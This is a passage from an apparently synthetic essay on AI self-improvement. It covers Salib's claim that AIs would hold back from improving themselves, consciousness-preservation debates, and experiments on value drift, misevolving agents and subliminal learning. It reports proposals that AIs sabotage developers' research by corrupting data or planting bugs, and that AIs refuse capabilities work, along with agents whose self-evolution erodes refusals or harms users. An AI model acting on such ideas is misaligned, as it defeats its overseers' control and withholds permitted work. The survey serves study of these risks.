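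Gans also leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly, without a separate specialist, and stay committed to its original goal. If it could, the restraint would disappear and the catastrophe could happen. Salib's case of two machines that share an objective gives a reason to doubt that an AI could do both.

### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align an improved version with its own goals. These abilities could arise in six orders, and Salib gives each order an initial rating for how dangerous it is to people.

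| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without ever pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
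| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

An AI that can improve itself will hold back only if it learns to align its successors last, after it has gained the ability to self-improve and recognized the risk. Salib's ratings obscure this. An AI that recognizes the risk and learns to align successors before it can improve itself will be ready to improve safely as soon as it can improve at all, whichever of the two came first. Yet Salib initially rates one of these orders low and the other high, although he later treats them together.

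Salib thinks an AI will most likely become able to see the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system. To see the risk, it has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to know this and be very good at machine learning research. Alignment probably comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned.

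Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easy enough for AIs to solve earlier, people would probably solve it soon too. But an AI might be able to align a successor with its own values much more easily than people could align an AI with theirs. Checking whether a successor had kept its predecessor's values would be easier for an AI with one simple, explicit goal than for one with something like Yudkowsky's 245 components of human value. If anyone built the simpler AI, it might be free to improve itself while AIs with more humanlike values were still holding back.

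### A plateau near human level

Salib predicts that once AIs are about as capable as an average person, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". Ordinary people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, so an AI at that level should too, and it would wait to improve itself until it could align its successors. That would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If the AI solved it first, it would align its successors with its own values.

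In 2024, Salib noted that GPT-4 could explain the danger one AI might pose to another but did not seem very good at machine learning research. By late 2026, Conitzer judged that AI had become good enough at programming and research to make recursive self-improvement seem plausible. As Salib expected, AIs could describe the risk before they could do much of the work of improving AI.

That knowledge doesn't seem to have made them reluctant. Conitzer asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and posed no threat to it, so we can learn little from the test about how an AI would treat a real rival. But the test does suggest that an AI can know about the risks and still not act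 on them.

Even if each AI wanted to avoid improving itself, competition might push them all to do it. Conitzer's analysis of when to start recursive self-improvement concerns companies and countries, but the players could also be AIs. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and the process does damage r to both players. The table shows one player's result in two versions of the game.

| | Neither starts | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Both start |
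|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, r = 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Damage does not add up, r = 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

If the damage adds up and r is 0.75, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start, although both would prefer that neither had. If the damage does not add up, perhaps because one explosion would already ruin everything, and r is 1.5, they face a stag hunt. Each should start only if the other will, so both will hold back if each is confident that the other will hold back.

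Salib thinks AIs might be better than people at coordinating to hold back. Only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first. Exact copies could predict each other's choices, and AIs might show each other their code. They could then cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, by running programs that hold back only if the other program would too.

But showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. According to Salib, an AI cannot align a successor because nobody can read the successor's goals from its weights. An AI that could read a rival's intentions from its weights might also be able to check a successor's, and would then have less reason to avoid improving itself. AIs could perhaps monitor each other's use of computers instead.

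Salib also suggests that AIs might stop people from building more capable systems, by corrupting their data, damaging their hardware or planting bugs in their code. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves. But an AI that sabotages its developers' research is already beyond their control, and it might also sabotage their attempts to correct it.

### Improvements that seem safe

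An AI might improve without risking its goals, for example by getting faster processors or running more copies of itself. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often act in ways their members did not intend. Building better hardware might require a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. A large increase in speed alone might also change an AI's priorities. A human mind running thousands of times faster, for instance, would struggle to deal with the slow physical world.

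Salib, posting as petersalib, replied to critics on the Alignment Forum. He agreed that some improvements carry less risk and that his argument applies only to improvements that might change an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He thought the safer improvements were less likely to transform an AI's capabilities. This restriction makes his claim easier to defend, but an AI could still become much more capable by methods the claim doesn't cover.

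Alexey Turchin divides AI self-improvement into levels such as hardware, learning, code and goals. He expects an AI to prefer gradual, low-level changes because they are more likely to keep its goals stable, and to risk a radical redesign mainly if it is under threat or short of time. He expects diminishing returns at each level but thinks that gains at different levels could multiply. Tenfold gains at three levels, for example, would make a thousandfold gain overall, unless the levels shared a bottleneck, such as experiments that take a month however fast the computer is. But if he is even partly right, a cautious AI could go well past human level without the changes that Salib thinks it would refuse.

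Small steps are also easier to undo, if somebody still wants to undo them. Salib points out that a successor with new goals would want to keep those goals, so it would not choose to reverse the change. The old version could stay in charge and hold the backups, but it would then have to control a more capable machine.

### AIs that do not mind being replaced

An AI may not care whether it continues to exist. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building AIs that place no value on their own survival and cannot take their own existence into account when they plan. Such an AI would have no self-interested reason to resist replacement.

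This would remove only part of Salib's worry. He says his concern is whether an AI's goals survive, not whether its successor counts as the same individual, and that an AI might gladly give way to a successor perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. An AI that doesn't mind being replaced may still object to a successor with different goals. But the proposed limit on planning might also stop an AI from working out what would happen to its goals if it were replaced. Such an AI could build a successor with quite different values without considering the difference.

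### What developers would do

AIs may not get to decide whether their successors are built. If a model refused to help, its developers could retrain it or give the work to another model. If 99 out of 100 AIs refused, the successor would come from the one that agreed, which may be the one that cares least about whether its values survive. Salib acknowledges that people could end the plateau by pushing AI past human level themselves, and competition between developers gives them a reason to do so.

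Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that AIs should refuse to help make AI more capable. He writes that people could stop but will probably fail to, while AIs may have different abilities or incentives. One reader objected that this works only if alignment is close to impossible, because if it is just out of reach for people, a slightly smarter machine might solve it and carry on with the research. Salib's argument requires only that alignment be harder than self-improvement, but if it is just a little harder, the pause could be too short to help anyone.

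Developers could also deliberately build in a refusal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an AI with a guarantee about what it will not help anyone do. It would refuse to help create a successor unless the successor also had such a guarantee, so the restriction could pass from one generation to the next. This would be extremely hard, because developers already struggle to steer one system reliably. Developers would probably also have to make the AI's goals harder to change, which would make mistakes harder to correct. And if the method worked, somebody could use it to lock a malicious principle into every later generation.

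## Preserving experience: Pearce, Chalmers and Bostrom

Salib's argument works just as well for machines that feel nothing. Some philosophers think that only conscious experience makes success worth having, and that an intelligence explosion made up of such machines would lose it.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce calls consciousness "the only reason anything matters at all". A landslide that buries a village is a tragedy, but one in an empty valley is neither good nor bad for anyone. In Pearce's view, a universe of unconscious machines would likewise be worth nothing, even if the machines proved deep theorems and built cities around distant stars, because nobody would enjoy any of it.

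If Pearce is right, friendship and music would be worth nothing without anyone to experience them. Experience would then be more like a number that multiplies the rest of Yudkowsky's 245 components of human value than one more component to add to them, and a world that lost it would have no value, however well it did on the others.

Chalmers makes the weaker claim that a life without consciousness would have much less meaning and value. This is compatible with the view that an unspoiled forest has some worth even if no creature ever sees it. Someone who holds that view could still regard the loss of all experience as a disaster without thinking that all value had been lost.

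A world without experience would contain no suffering, so it would be better than a world full of misery. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) notes that on some views even a universe of paperclips could be a good outcome for sentient beings. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm.

### Pearce's biological explosion

Pearce proposes that the intelligence explosion happen in people. They would use narrow AI, software good at particular tasks, to simulate the effects of changing their genes. They would then make the changes in their own brains and use their increased intelligence to design better software and further changes. Editing only embryos would be much slower, and Pearce thinks the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to build up.

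Pearce gives an example of how this might go wrong. Researchers gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, which helped the mice learn but also seemed to make them more sensitive to pain. Someone who copied the experiment might try to compensate by adding a pain-reducing variant of another gene, SCN9A. Each correction could have its own side effects, and Pearce expects accidents. The experiment also shows that a change meant to increase intelligence can unintentionally alter experience.

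Pearce's plan would keep people conscious throughout but deliberately change most of what they experience. He wants to abolish suffering and replace it with "gradients of bliss", so that people would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but their worst moments would be better than today's best. He says they could go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey. He also expects them to explore states of mind that people today cannot imagine, just as we cannot imagine what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes.

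The result would be what Pearce calls full-spectrum superintelligence. It would include the reasoning that IQ tests measure, along with a unified experience of the world, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters and an ability to explore many states of consciousness. He thinks faster digital computers will clearly improve only the reasoning that IQ tests measure.

His main reason is the binding problem. Different parts of the brain process the colour, shape and movement of a ball, yet a person sees one red ball rolling across the floor. Pearce suspects that quantum effects in the brain make this unity possible and that ordinary digital computers cannot reproduce it. He admits this is not a mainstream view. Tegmark estimated that such quantum states would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, which critics think is too short to be useful.

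The intelligence explosion Pearce envisions would be slow. He notes that a proper trial of a single genetic enhancement in long-lived people would take decades, and he expects messy political compromises for centuries. In 2020, he conceded that if a machine intelligence explosion is as close as some people think, there is unlikely to be time to make everyone happier first. His plan therefore works only if unconscious machines cannot produce an intelligence explosion sooner.

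In 2012, he doubted that they could, partly because he thought a machine without experience would struggle to predict how conscious people behave. It could learn simple habits, such as Fred's walk to the bus stop, but predicting anything deeper might require calculating the physics of his brain, which would take longer than the age of the universe. Language models make this argument much less convincing, because they learned how people think without simulating anyone's brain. They may not know what loneliness feels like, but a machine could be very powerful without knowing that.

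### Would feeling other people's pain make a machine kind?

Pearce argues that full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An intelligent agent represents the world accurately, and what it is like to be in agony is part of the world.
2. To represent somebody's agony fully, the agent has to feel something like it.
3. Agony is bad by its very nature, and whoever feels it wants it to stop, just as people pull their hands out of a fire without first consulting a moral theory.
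4. An agent that fully represented everyone's experience would therefore try to end everyone's suffering.

Pearce's model for the second step is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which a person who sees someone else get cut may feel pain too. He uses it to answer the objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer but don't care. He argues that they know this only as a person blind from birth knows that tomatoes are red.

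Mirror-touch may be peculiar to human brains. When the website Qualia Computing republished this part of Pearce's essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that people feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A superintelligence might work differently. Another commenter replied that such a machine would not be full-spectrum, although it could still take over the world. This reply saves Pearce's conclusion by making empathy part of the definition of full-spectrum superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that the first superintelligence will be full-spectrum.

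Even a machine that did feel other people's pain might not help them. Someone with mirror-touch who meets a badly burned stranger can stop her own pain by leaving the room. A machine could stop its pain by switching off its empathy, or by killing the stranger painlessly, as Muehlhauser and Helm's genie might. Other motives can also outweigh pain. A marathon runner with blisters may keep going for a medal, and a machine might likewise feel all the pain it caused but keep causing it to get something it wanted more.

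Pearce sees a gap between each creature wanting to be happy and anyone wanting happiness for all. He remarks that Genghis Khan was not trying to spread universal bliss. He thinks a superintelligence would close the gap because it would understand every point of view without bias. But even if it perfectly understood both Genghis Khan's delight in conquest and the suffering of his victims, it would still need some way to weigh one against the other.

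VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, makes a more cautious version of Pearce's claim. He thinks consciousness is probably necessary for empathy but not sufficient, and that empathy toward people might also require something like a human body. He reports that at least two companies hope to make AI safer by making it conscious, but he notes that the main threats to humanity's existence so far have come from humans, who are conscious.

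Pearce does not promise that a benevolent superintelligence would be kind to humans as they are. He finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form, given how they treat other animals. It might rebuild a person as a "blissful smart angel". If it followed classical utilitarianism, it might convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", uniform matter arranged for maximum bliss. This would end all intelligent life and preserve experience but hardly anything else that people care about. Muehlhauser and Helm feared a similar universe of tiny blissful minds, but Pearce's machine would reach that outcome by understanding suffering rather than by following a crude rule.

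### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers offers a faster way for people to stay involved. He sees four possibilities for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He prefers integration, which in the long run would probably mean giving up biological brains. People could do this by uploading, which transfers a mind from a brain to a computer, where it could run faster and be improved further.

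In one gradual method, tiny devices attach to a neuron, learn to copy its behaviour and then take its place. They repeat this until they have replaced the whole brain. The person behaves normally throughout and may not notice the procedure unless someone tells her about it.

Whether the finished upload would have experiences depends on what produces them. According to biological theories, only living tissue can, while in functionalist theories the right pattern of cause and effect is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans toward functionalism and gave his main argument for it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels.

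Chalmers asks the reader to suppose that the finished silicon brain feels nothing, even though each chip does exactly what its neuron did. Since the original brain had experiences, they must have disappeared during the replacement.

The experiences might have vanished all at once when a single chip replaced a neuron. In that case, a surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this bizarre because the basic laws of nature don't seem to contain such jumps.

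Or they might have faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble, and he complains about a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers thinks this is also very unlikely, so he concludes that Joe's experience probably never faded.

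*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a simpler version of the argument as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind. In this version, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness must stay the same after each replacement, including the last. This version is weak because it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but eventually there is no heap. Chalmers's version is stronger because he accepts that small losses could add up but argues that the intermediate stages would be too strange to believe.

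If Chalmers is right, people could move into computers without losing their capacity for experience, and any other system with the same detailed organization as a conscious brain would be conscious too. But this covers only copying a brain. In an intelligence explosion, the upload would then start to improve itself. Its organization might stay the same if it only ran faster, but might change if it replaced its visual system with a shorter program that gave the same answers by a different method. The argument would then no longer guarantee that the upload had any visual experience.

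Chalmers's argument might not help uploads even if its principle is true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organization. In that case, nobody could use it to move a mind into silicon.

### Who thinks Joe could be fading

Chalmers calls his case a plausibility argument, not a proof, and many philosophers reject it. He lists John Searle and Ned Block among those sympathetic to biological theories. Block has imagined the population of China organized so that each person acts as a neuron, and thinks it absurd that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion brain cells to produce a mind, but they do.

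Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts physically affect each other, would expect Joe's consciousness to fade. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) draws this conclusion from the views of two supporters, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, for a case in which a simulation takes over from the neurons. It then imagines that the patient himself supports the theory and keeps insisting that he is conscious, even though the theory implies that his consciousness is disappearing.

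That patient shows why Joe's sincerity proves little. The engineers designed every chip to keep his behaviour the same, so he would say the uniforms were bright red whether or not he saw them that way. People are usually right about whether they have a headache, but nobody has tested whether they would still be right after half their brain was replaced. Chalmers reasonably finds Joe's condition strange, but replacing half a brain is also strange, and ordinary experience may be a poor guide to its effects.

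Chalmers has a second argument, which he considers stronger. A surgeon installs a silicon copy of part of someone's visual system beside the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon produces an experience of blue where the neurons produce red, the person's experience dances between red and blue as the surgeon flicks the switch. Yet the person notices nothing, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals. Chalmers finds it incredible that anyone could miss such a change. But Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could well miss a real difference in experience if exactly the same signals reach the front of the brain.

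Even if an upload is conscious, it may not be the same person. Chalmers imagines that Dave makes a digital copy of himself and his original body survives. Most people would say that the man in the body is Dave and the copy is someone new, so it is hard to see why destroying the body would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers is unsure about this, but thinks gradual uploading is the safest method. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) questions that preference. If Dave survives a slow replacement of his brain but not an instant one, then at some point a tiny increase in speed must be enough to kill him, even though the finished brain is the same. The answer matters to Dave, but experience can survive an intelligence explosion even if he does not, as long as someone is conscious.

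### Selling off the mind in pieces

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how a society of uploads could lose consciousness without anyone wanting it to. The uploads can copy themselves, and they compete for work. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind that handle different tasks, so an upload can hire a specialised module instead of using its own abilities. It might first give up arithmetic because a hired module does its accounts more cheaply, then hire another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually another to make its decisions.

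Each purchase looks like an improvement, and the upload may be glad to have more time. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves, like people who knit their own jumpers, enjoy it but earn less and can afford fewer copies. In the end, the economy might consist of modules trading with each other, with no mind left that is complete enough to be conscious. Such a society could be far more advanced than any today but contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

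A slightly lower growth rate would be enough to make conscious agents a small minority. Suppose that conscious and unconscious agents start in equal numbers, and that the conscious ones grow by 9 per cent in each generation and the unconscious ones by 10 per cent. After 100 generations, there are about 2.5 unconscious agents for every conscious one, and after 500 there are about 96. If resources are unlimited, the conscious population still grows enormously, and its small share may not be much of a loss. But if all agents compete for the same limited supply of energy, the conscious population could disappear.

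Value preservation does not prevent this. Every conscious upload in Bostrom's scenario could value its inner life, refuse to rent any modules and pass that preference on unchanged to its copies, as Omohundro would expect. The population's values would still change, because agents with other values would leave more copies. Chalmers's argument does not rule out this outcome either, because it concerns chips that take over every function of the brain, whereas Bostrom's uploads stop performing the functions themselves.

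The story requires consciousness to be a net disadvantage. VanRullen lists several useful abilities that researchers have linked to consciousness, including forming concepts, reasoning in unfamiliar situations and monitoring one's own thinking. If machines need consciousness for any of these, competition would favour machines that have it. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses instead that a superintelligence would work without conscious experience. It compares consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs but a robot arm does not.

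The fact that consciousness evolved does not settle this. It may have been useful to animals, or it may have been a side effect of the way brains do something else useful. In either case, engineers might find a more efficient way to do the same work without consciousness, as they did when they built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings.

In a second scenario, Bostrom supposes that the agents stay conscious but lose everything that makes their lives good. People make jokes, dance, fall in love and talk to friends partly because these things once helped their ancestors survive and find mates. In a different economy, such habits might only waste time. The most successful agents might spend all their time on dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The agents could still have experiences, but few people would call this a good outcome.

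Bostrom thinks that avoiding both scenarios would probably require a singleton, his word for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a world government or one dominant AI. It could tax agents that gave up everything enjoyable and subsidise those that didn't. But it would have to keep valuing conscious life while it improved itself, perhaps for millions of years. So preserving experience this way also requires preserving the singleton's values, and if those values were bad, nobody could overrule it.

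### Kindness without feeling

A conscious AI that runs a children's hospital and cares about its patients could have either of two successors. The first would feel everything more vividly but enjoy frightening the children, so experience would survive without good values. The second would feel nothing but still work to ease the children's pain, because its goals would include their welfare. Parents would be right to choose the second.

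Pearce accepts that a machine without experience could behave well toward conscious beings, although he says it could not really know or care about them. Those beings would still benefit, so a good outcome does not require the machines to feel anything, as long as conscious beings exist and the machines protect them.

The unconscious successor would still need to know whom to protect. Suppose its goal is the welfare of all conscious beings, but it wrongly believes that digital copies of people are conscious. It might persuade every family to upload their children into a world without illness. The copies would say they were happy, but there might be no one left to feel happiness. If it instead wrongly believed that conscious copies were unconscious, it might delete millions of them to save electricity.

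### Could anyone tell whether experience had survived?

Chalmers observes that nobody has a "consciousness meter". In 2025, VanRullen found no consensus on which computations, if any, would make an AI conscious. Integrated information theory and biological naturalism imply that AI on ordinary silicon chips cannot be conscious. Other theories allow it, including global workspace theory, under which a system is conscious, roughly, when it makes information available to all its specialised parts at once. Inspectors who relied on different theories could therefore examine the same successor and reach opposite conclusions.

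VanRullen doubts that current AI is conscious. He thinks experience requires representations grounded in perception and action, such as knowing chocolate by seeing, smelling and touching it. He argues that language models know chocolate mostly through the word's relations to other words. He admits that his assumptions are unproven, and reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton is sure that current language models are conscious. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* guesses that they probably are not, but says its writers grow less certain every year.

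Asking the machine whether it is conscious would not help much. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. A successor could also learn to repeat whatever its predecessor said about its inner life.

Better theories might not solve the problem. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains that scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience it predicts from what is happening inside the brain with the experience they infer, usually from what the person reports. But the inside of a system can sometimes change without changing its reports. For example, engineers can "unfold" a network whose signals travel in loops into one whose signals only move forward, and both will give the same answers. Integrated information theory predicts different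 experiences for the two networks, but their reports are the same, so at least one prediction will conflict with the experience inferred from those reports. The paper argues that almost all current theories have this problem if reports and internal workings can vary independently.

Every new generation in an intelligence explosion could be a substitution of this kind. If its values had changed, it would probably act differently eventually, and people might notice, but if it had lost its capacity for experience, it might go on behaving exactly as a conscious successor would. This is a strong reason to keep humans and other animals alive alongside any digital successors, since people have much better grounds for believing that humans and other animals are conscious than that digital successors are.

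## Language models that learn from their own output or from each other: experiments on value drift

Researchers can look for value drift by comparing a system's behaviour before and after it improves itself. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed, but other systems retrain their model on tasks that the model generated, or give it notes on its earlier work. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote.

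### Agents that learn from their own work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies four ways an agent built on a language model can improve itself. The agent can retrain the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), store lessons in a memory, make or collect software tools, or reorganise its workflow (the series of steps it follows). The paper calls self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results "misevolution".

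To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them, while a computer checks the answers by running the code. Four versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion weights, all responded safely to fewer harmful requests after this training. When they repeated the training on two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its starting level.

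Another agent learned to use a computer by practising the tasks it had recently failed. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

It isn't clear how much of this decline comes from self-improvement. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single pass of training on harmless examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more willing to comply with harmful requests, so learning almost anything new may weaken a model's safety training. To isolate the effect of a model's own output, researchers need to compare training on it with training on the same amount of other data. Pu and colleagues report one such comparison, in which a Llama model was updated three times on news text and its political bias grew more with synthetic text than with real text. Training on a model's own output may therefore make some kinds of drift worse, though three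 updates of one model are weak evidence.

The memory and workflow tests used 160 requests to write malicious software. The memory agent first spent three rounds fixing software problems and summarising what had worked. The workflow agent reorganised its steps 20 times to do better on short programming exercises.

| Measure | Before | After self-improvement | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
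| Memory agent: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory agent: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow agent: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Instructions made both agents safer, but not as safe as they had been. The memory agent was told to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the workflow agent was told to consider safety when combining answers.

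The weights stayed the same in both experiments, so the models themselves can't have acquired new values. The final workflow had the model write three answers independently and then picked from them, often choosing the most detailed. If a model refuses 36.3 per cent of requests and its attempts are independent, it will refuse all three times in about 4.8 per cent of cases (0.363³). A final step that always chose an answer over a refusal would therefore produce almost exactly the drop that Shao and colleagues found. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Even so, a system can become much less safe without the model inside it becoming less cautious.

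Memories can change what an agent seems to be aiming for. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of which actions had earned good feedback. One medical agent merely reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8 per cent of cases with these memories, and never without them. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test shows that misleading memories can cause this behaviour but not how often agents would acquire them.

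In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds, and a test at round 50 showed no sign of a problem. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The experiments on tools had no earlier version to compare with, so they show carelessness rather than drift. For example, an agent might make a tool that unpacks archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of such cases ended unsafely. Models also almost never refused to adopt outside software that contained hidden malicious code. Two of them refused more than two thirds of the time when the researchers told them to check for danger first, so they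 could spot many of the problems but had not looked for them unprompted.

Self-improvement doesn't have to make a model less safe. Pu and colleagues' method, ReSI, compares several candidate successors and picks the one with the largest gain in safety, provided that it still helps with harmless requests. Four models went through one to three rounds. The agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* were trained or reorganised with rewards for success at tasks and no such selection for safety.

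### Values or wording: the SAHOO drift index

Refusal tests can only detect drift in the behaviour that somebody chose to test. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure it more generally. Their system asks a language model, Qwen3-8B, to do a task, scores the answer, and then prompts the model for a better one, for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, it compares the latest answer with the first and calculates a Goal Drift Index:

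GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

Semantic drift is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Lexical drift is the change in how often each word appears, and structural drift is the change in format, such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks. Distributional drift is how far a group of recent embeddings has moved. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgements of which answers had drifted. The system is supposed to stop if the index goes above 0.44.

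It also checks each answer against a list of constraints, such as that code must be valid or that the model must not invent facts. This part is called a "constraint-preserving loss". In machine learning, a loss is normally a penalty that training reduces by adjusting the weights. Here, the penalty is a list of the broken constraints in the next prompt, with an instruction to fix them. The process stops if an answer satisfies none of the constraints.

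Another safeguard stops the process if the risk of regression is too high, meaning that the next answer is too likely to be clearly worse than the best so far. Suppose the best score is 0.80, a fall of 0.05 counts as a regression, and the trend predicts a score of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A regression would then require a score of 0.75 or lower, at least one standard deviation below the prediction, which has a probability of about 16 per cent.

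Finally, the capability-alignment ratio is the gain in quality divided by the drift index, so a higher ratio means more improvement per unit of drift. Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on three types of task, with 63 tasks of each type.

| | Code | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at start and end | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.689 → 0.805 |
| Average drift index | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
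| Constraints satisfied | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Reported capability-alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Average gain divided by average drift | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Sahoo and colleagues do not explain the roughly eightfold gap for truthfulness, though an average of many ratios can differ from a ratio of two averages. They also report the share of tasks on which the answers settled as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. The exact figures therefore deserve little confidence.

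Average drift stayed below 0.44 for all three types, but the process was set to stop when drift exceeded 0.44, which would itself tend to keep the average below that level. Sahoo and colleagues expect drift would have been much higher without their safeguards, but they did not run the tasks without them.

The index also measures wording and format much more than values. If a model solved a programming exercise in one dense line and then rewrote the solution as twenty lines with comments, the change in format alone could add 0.21 to the index. Modest changes in the other parts of the index could bring it to 0.35, about the average in the experiment, with no change in values. But changing "do not give aspirin to a child" to "do give aspirin to a child" might hardly move the index, because almost every word would stay the same.

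There was little opportunity for lasting drift. Sahoo and colleagues call the result of each cycle an improved model, but they describe only a new prompt, not a change to the weights. The output could therefore change a great deal while the model itself stayed the same.

The constraint checks give better evidence about something close to a value. The model broke no constraints in code or mathematics, where the rules were easy to check, but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by inventing facts (91 times) or sounding too certain (48 times). Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent may lead the model to invent facts. If so, a system told only to improve its answers could gradually become less honest without anyone intending it.

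They also acknowledge that the index measures distance from the first version, whether or not that version was aligned. A model that started out dishonest and became honest would score badly on drift.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and co-authors reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

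1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model but never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a student trained with full fine-tuning named them only 3 per cent of the time. LoRA transmitted the trait far more strongly even though it can change less of the model. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, whereas LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how many independent directions it can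 have. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1, the lowest, adjusts 8,000.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning, did not occur in the Llama 3.1 model, and depended heavily on the prompt. In one experiment, the student was trained with a standard prompt that identified it as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 50.4 per cent of answers. Without the prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, not much more than the 8.9 per cent before training, which makes the preference more like a habit than a value.

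Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because low ranks need larger adjustments at each training step. When they tuned the step size separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They also found that full fine-tuning could transmit the trait, but only with orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. Repeating a small set of data more often did not have the same effect. Developers who train a successor on a huge amount of new output from its predecessor might therefore see transfer even with full fine-tuning.

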